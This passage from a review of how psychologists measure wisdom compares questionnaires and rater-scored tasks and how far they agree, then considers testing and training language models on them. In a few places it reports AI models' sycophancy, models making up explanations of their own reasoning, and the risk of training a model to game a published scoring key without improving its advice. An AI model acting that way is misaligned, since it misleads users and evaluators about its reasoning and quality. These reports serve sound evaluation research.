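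Ardelt's main defence was to word items negatively. All 14 cognitive items of the 3D-WS describe an absence of wisdom, such as the belief that people are either good or bad. She had tried positive items, including "I always try to get to the core of a problem", but dropped them because they attracted socially desirable answers or correlated weakly or negatively with the other items.

A person can reject an unwise statement without agreeing with a wise one. One reversed item reads "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own". A person may reject it because they habitually take responsibility for failures, or because they believe their life never goes wrong, and both earn the same points. Similarly, people who deny being callous don't necessarily report compassion. In Carinthia, the affective dimension of the 3D-WS had an alpha of only 0.61, and no single bad item explained the low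 value. An exploratory factor analysis suggested at least three separate groups of items: reversed ones about disliking people, reversed ones about not caring about other people's problems, and the three positively worded ones.

Jeste and his co-workers found a similar effect in the SD-WISE. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly until they let all the reversed items share an extra factor unrelated to wisdom. The five best combinations of items for the seven-item version all contained the same four reversed items, and the three items most strongly related to the total in the final version are all reversed. These items may be the best indicators of wisdom, but they may also correlate with each other partly because of their wording. Negative wording may also disadvantage older people. The cognitive dimension of the 3D-WS correlated at −0.39 with age in Carinthia, and Glück and her co-workers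 suggest that reversed items, which take more effort to process, could be part of the reason.

Another remedy is to ask people about one event instead of their whole character, as the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale does. *Wisdom, bias and balance* (Brienza et al., 2018) tested the scale with 4,463 participants, and its scores appeared to be independent of both self-deception and impression management. People probably have less room to flatter themselves when they recall a specific event than when they describe what they are generally like. But they still have to remember how they reasoned, and to have noticed it at the time.

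### Why a steady score can still be wrong

The man who has never caught himself being one-sided agrees that he considers all sides, imagines how others feel and learns from his mistakes, because these statements fit his picture of himself. If other participants also answer according to their self-images, some more flattering than others, the items will correlate and alpha will be high. Their self-images will probably not change much in ten months, so retest stability will be high too. Both results are therefore possible even if the questionnaire measures only how wise people think they are.

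People would answer some items consistently even if their self-image changed. A person who has overcome many painful events by March will still have overcome them the following January, so high stability on such items shows only that people remember their lives.

Mood may also be something the scores have in common. *A new scale for assessing wisdom based on common domains*, the original SD-WISE study of 524 adults, found only small correlations with well-being and emotional distress, and took this as a sign that the scale was not just a general measure of people's mental state. In the later study of 1,786 people, the correlation with happiness was 0.54, compared with 0.13 in the original, and the correlation with depressive symptoms was −0.49, compared with −0.08. By the original study's reasoning, these larger correlations weaken the case that the scale measures more than general mental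 state. Part of the overlap comes from the items themselves, since a depressed person is likely to agree with "I cannot filter my negative emotions" and loses wisdom points for it.

Ardelt would object that wise people really are happier. She considers the ability to stay contented in hard times a core characteristic of wisdom, so she would distrust a wisdom scale that was unrelated to well-being. She may be right, but a survey that measures wisdom and well-being once, by self-report, cannot show whether wisdom makes people happy or happiness makes them describe themselves as wise. Jeste and colleagues acknowledge that objective measures would be preferable, but say that no validated, practical ones were available.

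### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

Researchers also give personality and value questionnaires to language models. They put a statement and the answer options into the prompt, ask for a number, and score the result as they would for a person. But while a person can at least draw on memories of what they have done, a chatbot's answer depends on the text it learned from and on later training, in which developers usually reward it for sounding considerate and open-minded.

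In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared models' self-reported traits with their behaviour in separate tasks on matters such as risk-taking and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Training models to follow instructions made their self-reports more stable and gave them a more human-like pattern of correlations, which a reliability study would count as an improvement. But the self-reports did not reliably predict behaviour, and the associations that did appear often differed from those in humans. Instructing a model to adopt a persona changed its self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour.

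Shen, Clark and Mitra found a similar gap for values in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). They asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed those values or went against them, in scenarios covering twelve cultures and eleven social topics. The models' choices matched their stated values imperfectly, and the degree of match varied a good deal between models and scenarios. This was a fairly easy test, since the models only had to choose actions from descriptions, not carry them out.

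Neither study used a wisdom scale, but there is little reason to expect one to do better. A model's high rating of itself on looking at all sides of a problem is no evidence that it will do so when a parent asks about a disobedient child. Some items make even less sense for a model than for a person. Sixteen of the 40 items on the SAWS concern painful or important experiences and thinking about one's past, so a chatbot can score high on them only by claiming experiences it hasn't had.

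Training on the score would make matters worse. The SD-WISE has 28 statements and a published scoring key, so developers could reward a model for picking the best-scoring number for each statement without changing the advice it gives. With the SAWS, they would also be rewarding false statements about its past. The items are more useful as a source of criteria for judging answers. "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" can become "Does this reply consider the problem from more than one side?", but someone other than the respondent has to read the reply and decide.

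## Tasks whose answers are scored by raters

Paul Baltes and his co-workers in Berlin developed the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, a test that asks participants about the lives of invented people and has trained raters score the answers. Baltes held that wisdom is expert knowledge about life. If so, researchers can test it much as they would test chess skill, by setting a problem and seeing how well the person handles it.

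### The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm

A participant practises thinking aloud on a few warm-up tasks and then gets a short description of a difficult problem. In one problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to leave home immediately. In another, the life-review problem, people look back and realise they have not achieved what they once wanted. The participant says aloud what someone in that position could consider and do. Researchers record and transcribe the answer, and raters score it on five criteria.

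Glück and colleagues used the life-review problem in their 2013 study in Carinthia. To save money, they transcribed the answers of only 94 of their 170 participants. Ten students, two for each criterion, trained with the Berlin group's manual and received 300 euros each. They rated every answer from 1 to 7 by how closely it matched an ideal response.

Suppose a participant says this:

> It depends how old he is. My uncle wanted to be a musician and ended up selling tyres, and at fifty he was very bitter. You can still change course at thirty, but probably not at seventy. He should write down what he did manage, because people forget that, and then pick one bit of the old plan that's still possible, like joining a local band. He should also talk to the family before spending money on it. Some people are fine without reaching their goals. I don't know whether it would work for him.

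The table shows one plausible set of scores for this invented answer. The last column gives the correlation between the ratings of the two students who scored each criterion in Klagenfurt.

| Criterion | What raters look for | Score | Rater correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowledge of human nature, relationships and how people develop | 3 | 0.68 |
| Procedural knowledge | Strategies for dealing with life problems | 5 | 0.72 |
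| Life-span contextualism | Attention to age, life phase and circumstances | 4 | 0.47 |
| Value relativism | Awareness and acceptance of differences in what people value | 2 | 0.61 |
| Uncertainty | Recognising that life is unpredictable, and dealing with it | 3 | 0.53 |

The answer does best on procedural knowledge because it offers several steps someone could take this week. It takes age into account but not health, money or the chances the uncle had when he was young. It contains some knowledge of people (disappointment can turn into bitterness, and people forget what they have achieved) but nothing about why people look back on the past. A model answer that Glück and colleagues print for this criterion includes the point that old people often do this to find meaning or a pattern in their lives.

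The lowest score is for value relativism. The speaker grants that some people are fine without reaching their goals, but never considers that the uncle and his family might disagree about what counts as a successful life. On uncertainty, the speaker admits not knowing whether the advice would work but suggests no way to deal with that, such as trying the band for three months. Another rater might give a 5 here for the opening "it depends", and both scores would be defensible.

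The average is 3.4, higher than the comparison group's 2.62 in Klagenfurt. Most people scored in the lower half of the task's scale, although most of their questionnaire scores were in the upper half. The task therefore leaves more room than the questionnaires do to distinguish people at the top.

Participants also find it harder to make a good impression on purpose, since they know neither the criteria nor that the researchers are interested in wisdom. In an earlier experiment by Glück and Baltes, asking people to give a wise response lowered some participants' scores. Participants can still say what they think sounds good, even if they don't believe it.

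### Why pooling raters helps

Correlations of 0.47 and 0.53 between two raters are rather low. Other studies have found closer agreement, and Glück and colleagues suspect that even well-trained students are worse raters for this task than middle-aged academics. Yet the sum of all ten ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85.

A rating reflects both the quality of the answer and the peculiarities of the rater. One student may be tired, and another may have a family connection to the topic. If these peculiarities are unrelated, they partly cancel out when researchers add the ratings together. The formula for alpha applies here too, with raters in place of items. For life-span contextualism, a correlation of 0.47 between raters gives the combined score of two raters a reliability of about 0.64. Ten raters with the same correlation would reach 0.90.

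The figure of 0.85, however, reflects correlation between the criteria as well as agreement between raters. The total is reliable partly because people who did well on one criterion tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.76. With ten ratings, 0.85 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.36 between pairs of ratings, and most of those pairs concern different criteria.

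That pattern could arise because the criteria all reflect wisdom, or because all ten students were impressed by long, articulate answers. Each student scored only one criterion, so a good impression on one could not affect the same student's score on another, but they all read the same transcripts. The total score was not significantly related to vocabulary (0.13), which is mildly reassuring, although a multiple-choice vocabulary test does not measure how well someone talks.

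### Asking about real conflicts

The Berlin task concerns what psychologists call general wisdom, which is insight into human life in general. Personal wisdom is insight into one's own life, and a person might have much more of one than of the other.

The Bremen Wisdom Paradigm, developed by Charlotte Mickler and Ursula Staudinger, uses the same method but asks participants to talk about what they are like as a friend, both in general and in difficult situations. Glück and Weststrate list the five criteria as rich self-knowledge, strategies for growth and self-regulation, "interrelating the self", "self-relativism" and tolerance of ambiguity. For example, a woman who says only that she is a loyal friend shows little self-knowledge. She shows more if she says that she tends to disappear when friends fall ill, that this began with her father's illness, and that she now makes herself phone them.

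Another approach is to ask people about something that actually happened to them. Glück and colleagues interviewed participants about a very difficult experience and a serious conflict, asking how they and their opponent had felt, what they did, how they saw it now and whether they had learned anything. A separate panel of 28 students gave each interview an overall wisdom rating from 0 to 3. Interviews like these get closer to a person's real life, but they are hard to compare because one participant might describe a quarrel over a hedge and another a disputed inheritance.

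Igor Grossmann and his co-workers developed wise-reasoning tasks, which go back to giving everyone the same problem. People read about a conflict between individuals or groups and say how they think it will unfold, why, and what should be done. In *Wisdom, bias and balance*, Brienza and colleagues gave 240 people a summary of the conflict over Crimea in March 2014, just after the referendum there. Two raters scored the written answers from 0 to 2 on recognising the limits of one's knowledge, expecting uncertainty and change, considering other people's perspectives, looking for compromise and caring about a resolution. Unlike the Berlin raters, they gave no marks for knowledge itself, so someone who knew little about Ukraine could still do well.

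Rating answers is slow and expensive, and studies that use it typically have fewer than 150 participants. The scoring manuals also differ from one kind of problem to another, which makes the scores difficult to compare. Brienza and colleagues built the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale to avoid both problems. Participants recall a recent conflict with a colleague or friend and answer questions to reconstruct where they were, what happened, and what they thought and felt. They then rate from 1 to 5 how much they did each of 21 things at the time, such as "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us". The scale's internal consistency (alpha) was above 0.90 in every sample.

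No rater is involved, so the scale is a self-report. To check whether it seemed free of self-flattery only because of the choice of items, the researchers rewrote similar items as general statements about what a person is like. Scores on the general version correlated at 0.17 with self-deception and 0.30 with impression management, compared with −0.05 to 0.07 for the version about a specific conflict. The lower correlations therefore seem to come from asking about one occasion rather than from the choice of items.

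Self-reports that are free of flattery can still be inaccurate. After writing about Crimea, participants completed a version of the scale about the reasoning they had just done. Their answers were only weakly related to the raters' scores, with a regression coefficient of 0.19. Brienza and colleagues fairly point out that self-reports and observers agree about as weakly on other psychological characteristics, but these participants were describing reasoning they had written down a few minutes earlier.

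### How much wisdom depends on the situation

In experiments by Ethan Kross and Igor Grossmann, people reasoned more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. They were more willing, for example, to admit what they did not know and to consider how someone else might see the matter. When the researchers asked them to look at their own problem as an outsider would, the difference disappeared. The Berlin task is always about somebody else's problem, so its scores may overstate how wisely people reason about their own.

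On the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, people also reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with friends than about conflicts at work. In diary research by Grossmann and colleagues, the wisdom of the same person's reasoning varied from one occasion to the next about as much as personality characteristics do.

Brienza and colleagues also retested nearly 300 people at least two years later, asking each time about a recent conflict. The two scores correlated at 0.48. Scores presumably changed partly because the conflicts differed and partly because the people had changed. The general questionnaires were no more stable in this study. In small groups of about 40 people, their correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.54. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale had the lowest, although Ardelt had found a correlation of 0.85 for it over ten months.

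These results imply that one conflict or one life-review problem is not enough to measure a person's wisdom. If scores for any two conflicts correlate at 0.48, the formula used for raters gives a reliability of about 0.79 for the average over four conflicts. In *Wisdom in time* (2025), Grossmann, Smith and colleagues likewise argue that variation with context matters for how psychologists measure intellectual humility, open-mindedness and perspective-taking.

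Averaging scores suits a psychologist who wants to know what somebody is generally like, but a developer also cares how much the scores vary from one problem to another. If a chatbot gives excellent advice on inheritance disputes and bad advice on leaving a violent partner, a good average doesn't help the person asking about the partner.

### Wisdom or knowledge about wisdom

Monika Ardelt's objection to the Berlin task is more basic. She argues that intelligent people may give a very wise answer about an invented life and then act much less wisely when something similar happens to them. In her view, the task measures knowledge about wisdom rather than wisdom itself. The uncle's niece, for example, may know that a bitter man should count his achievements and still be bitter about her own disappointments.

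The Berlin group can accept most of this description and still keep the task, because they set out to measure expertise. They also deny that this expertise is just book learning. In their studies, people with higher scores tended to have more life experience, to be more open to experience and to hold values that favour other people's development, which one would not expect if the task only tested what people had read.

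The Klagenfurt results give each side some support. Scores on the task correlated at 0.37 with openness to experience but not significantly with either of two intelligence tests, so the task does not just measure intelligence. However, scores correlated at −0.01 with empathy and almost exactly zero with self-acceptance, and Ardelt would expect a wise person to care about others as well as understand them. But the researchers measured empathy with a questionnaire, and people who describe themselves as caring do not always act that way.

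To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give people the task and then observe how they cope with real crises. Glück and Weststrate note that surprisingly little research has examined how wisdom scores relate to the way people handle difficult situations. Their own model combines both views. It holds that acting wisely under stress requires knowledge and reasoning skills as well as the ability to stay calm, empathetic and open-minded, so people who reason wisely in the laboratory may not act wisely in a crisis.

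The objection is weaker when a user asks a chatbot for advice, because the chatbot contributes only its reply and the user has to stay calm and act. If the reply contains sound knowledge about life, raters using the Berlin criteria are right to give it credit. But developers increasingly let models act for people, for instance by sending an angry email or cancelling a contract. A model's thoughtful essay about anger is weak evidence of whether it will send the email, much as a model's stated values don't reliably predict its actions.

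### A benchmark for machine wisdom

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) proposed using wise-reasoning tasks to test AI. Johnson and colleagues regard wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone cannot solve, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or nobody can list the possible outcomes. A wise reasoner has rules of thumb, such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost", and the judgment to choose between them in a given case. They think current models are weakest at this judgment, which includes knowing what one doesn't know and balancing different viewpoints.

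Most existing tests of this kind of self-monitoring check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. That works for questions with known answers, but not for the family quarrels and career decisions where people need wisdom. Johnson and colleagues would instead start from the dilemmas psychologists give to people and have human raters, such as experts, score a model's reflections against fixed criteria. Other models could do the scoring if their scores converge.

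The published dilemmas are probably in the models' training data, so the proposal calls for new ones, detailed enough to resemble real situations. Some should be dilemmas that an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Raters should judge the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Johnson and colleagues still see the benchmark as a first step, and they want developers to introduce such systems slowly because no test can replace real-world experience.

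Scores may converge because the raters share a bias, as when ten students all like long answers or two models learned from much the same text. Comparing a model's scores with those of good human raters is more informative, although any flaws in the human ratings also affect this check.

### Models as raters

Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024), in *Shadows of wisdom*, tested language models on material close to what the benchmark would use. They had 347 Canadian and American adults write reflections on a conflict at work, and expert coders marked the texts for features such as intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise. GPT-4 and other models then classified the same texts and agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of classifications. The median Cohen's kappa for the best models was 0.80, where 0 means agreement no better than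 chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

This is a strong result, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. But deciding whether a text contains perspective-taking is easier than deciding whether to score it 3 or 5. Two of the best classifiers were also somewhat worse at recognising intellectual humility, arguably the easiest feature for people and models to imitate with a stock phrase.

Results from related tasks suggest that agreement between LLM and human raters depends heavily on the set-up. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, used GPT-4o to score school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a rubric, scored examples and repeated scoring to check consistency, GPT-4o reached a kappa between 0.731 and 0.754 with human scorers. When the researchers took the context out of the prompts and removed human oversight, kappa fell to −0.051,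 slightly worse than chance. They made both changes at once, so the result does not show which mattered more.

A model can also rank situations much as people do but rate most of them differently. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two older OpenAI models predicted how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to predict ratings that were too favourable for good and neutral actions and too harsh for bad ones.

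Such errors matter less when a developer only needs to know which of two answers is better, since stretching a scale doesn't change their order. They matter more if the developer sets a minimum score or adds up scores on several criteria. For example, a rater model that exaggerates differences in compassion but not in practical knowledge would give compassion more weight in the total than anyone intended.

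### Models as test-takers

Most evidence on how well models answer such problems comes from tasks that resemble the wisdom tests. Dorian Hatch and colleagues compared ChatGPT with experienced therapists on written couples-therapy scenarios, including one in which a partner dismisses the other's depression. Fortune's *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs. ChatGPT, the latter wins* (2025) reports that 830 people judged the responses. According to Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Therapists*, the judges rated ChatGPT's responses higher on principles of psychotherapy and struggled to tell which responses came from a machine.

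A current model would very probably do well on the Berlin task too. The internet is full of advice on questions like the life-review problem, and a model can cover age, health, money, family and culture in a few paragraphs. But high ratings from readers do not show that the advice is good. The couples in the scenarios were not real clients, so nobody could see whether a relationship got better or worse after each response.

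Models may also differ from one another, particularly on value relativism. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) compared how several chatbots handle competing values and found ChatGPT 4o the least pluralistic. The Berlin criterion of value relativism rewards accepting that people differ in what they value, so a less pluralistic model might lose marks on it while doing well on practical advice.

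### Meeting the criteria in words alone

The crudest way to score wisdom is to count phrases. For *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025) recorded 100 people in India, aged 10 to 39, thinking aloud about 13 drawings of everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with a lost wallet. They then matched the transcripts against lists of expressions. They treated "I might be wrong" and "it depends" as signs of intellectual humility, "I think" as a sign of reflectiveness, and "call the police" as a sign of concern for others. They used 21 rules to combine the results into a wisdom score, which correlated at only about 0.20 to 0.22 with established wisdom scales.

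An answer can easily get such a score without saying anything useful. Someone could answer the life-review problem with "I might be wrong, and it depends on the person, but I think everyone's path is different." That sentence contains two markers of humility and one of reflectiveness, but it would not help the tyre salesman. A trained Berlin rater would presumably give it a low score, because an ideal response says what the advice depends on and what to do in each case.

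Some AI rubric designers have anticipated the problem. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) contains a scoring guide with a "pseudo-depth" check, which warns against phrases such as "embrace the void" that are unconnected to the user's situation. Only replies that give this particular person something to act on can get the top mark for depth. The guide also treats conditional advice as a form of humility. For example, a reply can tell the user that they are right if their account is complete, but should reconsider if they left out a certain fact. This is much better than "it depends", because it tells the user which fact would change the answer.

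A rubric like this catches empty answers, but a fluent model can also produce substantive ones. For some of the Berlin criteria that is acceptable, because a practical plan or a correct observation about ageing is still in the reply however the model arrived at it. Uncertainty is different because "I don't know" also describes the speaker's own knowledge. A person who says it has usually noticed a gap in what they know, but a model may write it because similar answers in its training data ended that way, or because raters rewarded it.

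*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) warns of "reasoning-shaped text" with no valid reasoning behind it. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models often make up explanations of their own reasoning, and warn that an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Asking the model to explain its answer therefore doesn't solve the problem, since the explanation may also have no valid reasoning behind it.

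Testers want to infer from a few dozen answers how the model will respond to millions of people, so it matters to them whether the model uses humble phrases out of habit. If it does, it will also use them where confidence would be wiser. This matters little to a user who has already received one good reply.

Testers could look for such habits by changing one detail of a problem. For example, the 15-year-old who wants to leave home immediately could have quarrelled with her parents over a phone in one version and be afraid of her stepfather in another. A wise answer to the first might explore both sides and suggest waiting a few days. A wise answer to the second would put her safety first, and a balanced discussion of how families differ in their values would be a serious mistake. A model that gave much the same thoughtful reply to both might score well on each criterion with a rater who saw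 only the first version.

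## How far the measures agree with each other and with people nominated as wise

If the questionnaires and the rated tasks all measure wisdom, people who do well on one should usually do well on the others. In their 2013 study in Carinthia, Glück and colleagues gave the same people the SAWS, the 3D-WS, the ASTI and the life-review problem from the Berlin task. To include people with a reputation for wisdom, they used newspapers and radio to ask the public to nominate particularly wise people they knew, and did not accept self-nominations. Of the 82 people nominated, 47 agreed to take part. The 123 controls came mostly from a commercial random sample of about 1,600 residents, only about a tenth of whom accepted the invitation.

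### Agreement between the four instruments

All the correlations between the instruments were positive and statistically significant, but most were low. The right-hand column of the table shows what they would be if the instruments had no random error.

| Pair of instruments | Correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| ASTI and 3D-WS | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ASTI and SAWS | 0.50 | 0.58 |
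| ASTI and Berlin task | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| SAWS and 3D-WS | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 3D-WS and Berlin task | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| SAWS and Berlin task | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Two scores that correlate at 0.25 share about 6 per cent of their variation. If both follow a bell curve, someone in the top quarter on the 3D-WS has about a 36 per cent chance of also being in the top quarter on the Berlin task, compared with 25 per cent if the tests were unrelated.

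Random error always pulls correlations towards zero, so some of the disagreement might come from careless answers and inconsistent raters. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The 3D-WS had an alpha of 0.86 and the Berlin task 0.85, which gives

0.25 / √(0.86 × 0.85) ≈ 0.29

Correcting for random error changes the correlation little because both instruments are fairly reliable. Random error could reduce a perfect correlation to the observed one only if each instrument had a reliability of about 0.25.

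Alpha misses the variation from one problem to another, and the Berlin score came from a single problem. But even if the score's reliability across problems were as low as 0.5, the corrected correlation would rise only to 0.38. The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. Glück and colleagues had Berlin scores for only about 94 people, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.25 runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.43. They also suspect that people who agree to long interviews about painful experiences are more alike in wisdom than the general population, which would lower the correlations somewhat. Even together, these problems probably don't explain why the correlation is so far below what one would expect from two tests of the same thing.

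The 3D-WS also correlated more strongly with some measures of other traits than with most other wisdom measures. Its correlation was 0.63 with people's reports of how well they handle their own emotions and 0.59 with openness to experience. For convergent and discriminant validity, it should generally correlate more strongly with other wisdom measures than with measures of different traits.

### Factors that follow the instruments

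Glück and colleagues suggested that the instruments might disagree because they measure different types of wisdom. They distinguished personal wisdom, general wisdom, and "other-related" wisdom, which is a caring concern for particular people and for humanity. In content, the SAWS and the ASTI mostly concern personal wisdom, the Berlin task and the cognitive dimension of the 3D-WS concern general wisdom, and the affective dimension of the 3D-WS concerns other-related wisdom. If this explanation is right, scores should group by type, whichever instrument they come from.

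The researchers entered 14 scores into a factor analysis: the five SAWS components, the ASTI total, the three dimensions of the 3D-WS and the five Berlin criteria. They found three factors, which together explained 65 per cent of the variation. One consisted mainly of the Berlin criteria, another of the 3D-WS dimensions and a third of the SAWS components, with the ASTI spread over all three. The factors correlated with one another at only 0.11 to 0.17.

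Glück and colleagues take this as partial support for their three types of wisdom, and a few details fit. For example, the cognitive dimension of the 3D-WS had a secondary loading of 0.37 on the Berlin factor (a loading expresses how strongly a score is tied to a factor). But its loading on the factor it shared with the rest of the 3D-WS was 0.75, so its instrument mattered much more than the type of wisdom it was supposed to represent. The main exception was the openness component of the SAWS, which was more closely related to the 3D-WS than to the rest of the SAWS.

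Scores within one instrument can correlate for reasons that have little to do with wisdom. All five Berlin criteria were scored from a single transcript per person, and most 3D-WS items are reverse-scored. Different instruments also conflict in some of their content. People who said they often think about their past, which raises scores on the SAWS, scored slightly lower on the reflective and cognitive dimensions of the 3D-WS (−0.16 and −0.22).

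### The people nominated as wise

The nominees had higher average scores than the controls on every instrument: 4.62 against 4.27 on the SAWS, 3.82 against 3.60 on the 3D-WS, 3.35 against 3.07 on the ASTI, and 3.17 against 2.62 on the Berlin task. Whether someone was a nominee explained 14 per cent of the variation in ASTI scores, 8.5 per cent for the SAWS, and just over 6 per cent for each of the other two. Judging by these averages and the spread around them, a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen control about 74 times in 100 on the ASTI and about 65 times in 100 on the Berlin task, compared with 50 by chance.

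The nominees were also better educated. Thirty-eight per cent had a university degree, compared with 13 per cent of all controls and under 9 per cent of the 47 controls whose Berlin answers the researchers transcribed. The nominees knew more words too, but were no better at inductive reasoning. When Glück and colleagues controlled for education and vocabulary, the differences on the questionnaires barely changed. On the Berlin task, the share of variation explained by nomination fell from 6.4 to 4.6 per cent, and the difference was no longer quite significant (p = 0.057).

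That doesn't make the Berlin task clearly worse than the 3D-WS, where the corresponding figure was 5.9 per cent. The 3D-WS result rests on nearly twice as many people, so a similar difference was easily significant. Whether to control for education at all is also debatable. If people who want to understand life also tend to study longer, the adjustment removes some of the wisdom along with the verbal fluency. An earlier study by the Berlin group, *People nominated as wise*, dealt with education by comparing distinguished nominees with highly educated younger and older people. It also included older clinical psychologists, to check whether the group's own idea of wisdom favoured psychologists.

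Nomination is a weak criterion for wisdom. Some nominators knew their nominee far better than others did. Each also used their own idea of wisdom, which a confident talker with a degree may fit more readily than a quiet neighbour who occasionally gives good advice. Thirty-five of the 82 nominees never took part, and some of them may have been too modest to accept the description. The control group may also have included wise people whose friends did not respond to the radio appeal for nominations. After the interviews, the researchers thought that few people in either group had shown impressive levels of wisdom.

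Errors of this kind make the groups look more alike, so even a good test of wisdom might have explained only a modest share of the variation. Other errors could exaggerate the difference between the groups. For example, if the nominees knew why the researchers had invited them, some may have described themselves as wiser than they otherwise would have.

Glück and colleagues also compared the measures with students' ratings of the wisdom shown in interviews about a difficult event and a serious conflict. The SAWS correlated at 0.26 and the ASTI at 0.32 with the ratings for the difficult event, and the 3D-WS correlated at 0.26 with the ratings for the conflict. The Berlin task correlated at 0.20 with the ratings for the difficult event and 0.22 with those for the conflict, although it is much more like an interview than the questionnaires are.

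### What other people think of one's wisdom

Uwe Redzanowski and Judith Glück found no correlation between people's assessments of their own wisdom and their peers' ratings of it, according to a short report in Dawn (2014).

In Carinthia, by contrast, people whom somebody considered wise gave themselves somewhat higher scores. The two results can both be right, because people nominate someone who struck them as exceptional, while peer raters also have to rank the many people in the middle, who are harder to tell apart. The results may also differ because calling oneself wise is different from agreeing that one can laugh at one's mistakes.

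A zero correlation does not show whether the person or their friends are mistaken. Friends see what a person does but little of the thinking behind it, and the person may know the thinking but not how it comes across. Either way, a developer who wants answers that other people recognise as wise has little reason to rely on the writers' ratings of their own wisdom.

### Two portraits of the wise person

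*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, a much broader paper by Mengxi Dong, Nic Weststrate and Marc Fournier, reports that different wisdom measures usually correlate at 0.20 to 0.40. This fits the Austrian figures, which come from one study in one province and could be a fluke. The paper's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, addresses the separate question of what kind of person gets a high score. It covers five self-report scales and three rated tasks, and draws on 16 to 68 articles and unpublished projects for each broad topic, such as intelligence or age.

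The table gives some of the pooled correlations. Those in brackets are too close to zero to count as statistically significant.

| Characteristic | Self-report scales | Rated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Personal growth and purpose in life | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Intelligence | (0.03) | 0.15 |
| Self-esteem | 0.33 | (0.03) |
| Agreeableness | 0.28 | (0.04) |
| Extraversion | 0.26 | (0.03) |
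| Neuroticism | −0.30 | (−0.05) |
| Life satisfaction | 0.30 | (0.09) |

People with high scores on the questionnaires describe themselves as sociable, kind, calm and satisfied with life. People who do well on the tasks are somewhat more open and somewhat more intelligent than average, but no happier with themselves. Dong and colleagues consider the two profiles complementary. They liken the difference to the one between everyday creativity, which people experience in themselves, and creativity that others recognise.

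Another possible explanation is that people who describe themselves favourably do so on every questionnaire. Dong and colleagues tested this by checking whether the wisdom scales most prone to socially desirable answers were also most closely tied to personality traits. They were not, but the researchers had pooled figures on social desirability for only four scales and advise caution. The 3D-WS had the highest correlation with social desirability, at 0.27, compared with 0.10 for the SAWS, despite Ardelt's reversed items.

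The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale is a self-report about a single conflict. Its correlations with self-esteem, conscientiousness and neuroticism were all statistically indistinguishable from zero, much like those of the rated tasks. The favorable picture of wise people that other questionnaires give may therefore be due more to asking people to sum themselves up than to self-report in general, although few studies have used this scale. Dong and colleagues add that a task shows how wise people can be when they make an effort, whereas on a questionnaire people report how wise they usually are.

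They still conclude that the instruments capture different aspects of the same phenomenon, partly because both the questionnaires and the tasks correlate with openness and growth. This is weak evidence, because if openness were all they had in common, their correlations with it (0.34 and 0.18) would produce a correlation of only 0.06 between them. Narcissism, which theorists regard as close to the opposite of wisdom, showed no reliable correlation with either kind of instrument, though only four samples had measured it.

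The choice of measure can affect which values seem to go with wisdom. One study in *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six wisdom measures with the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire on what people consider important in life. The 3D-WS had six significant correlations with values, the ASTI five, the interview about a difficult event one, and the other three measures none. In these correlations, people with higher wisdom scores tended to care more about independence and the welfare of others and less about power and security. Counting significant results exaggerates the differences between measures, because one correlation may fall just above the threshold and another just below it. Even so, a developer trying to find out what wise people value would get a fairly definite answer from the 3D-WS and hardly any from half of the measures.

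### One broad construct or several

Glück and Weststrate think psychologists are measuring different parts of wisdom, rather than several different things that share a name. They compare wisdom researchers to the blind men in an Indian story who each touch one part of an elephant and give incompatible descriptions of it. They think wise behaviour under stress takes both knowledge and a calm, caring disposition, so they don't expect a measure of one to agree closely with a measure of the other.

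A construct can be useful even if its parts are only loosely related. Decathletes who are good at the shot put are not always the fastest over 100 metres, but their total score is meaningful because the rules set which events count and how to add them up. Wisdom researchers have no such rules for choosing and combining the parts of wisdom. Treating a single instrument as a measure of wisdom is also roughly like judging a decathlon on the shot put alone, because it leaves out the other parts.

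Correlations can also understate how much one quality depends on another. *Looking Beyond Linear* examined 155 people and found a triangular pattern between wisdom and well-being. People with high wisdom scores tended to have high well-being, but people with high well-being could have almost any wisdom score. If the parts of wisdom were related like this, with one necessary but not sufficient for another, their correlations might also be low. The study makes this more plausible but did not test it, because it did not examine how the parts of wisdom depend on each other.

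The best evidence for a common core comes from Glück (2017), in *Measuring Wisdom*. She had raters score the same interview transcripts, in which 94 of the Carinthian participants discussed a difficult event, according to four conceptions of wisdom: Ardelt's three dimensions, the Berlin criteria, the Bremen criteria and her own model, which includes reflectivity and empathy. Lay raters also scored the transcripts, using their own understanding of wisdom. All these ratings correlated above 0.60 with one another, averaging 0.72. Ratings based on Ardelt's dimensions and on the Berlin criteria also correlated at 0.72, although the 3D-WS and the Berlin task correlate at only 0.25.

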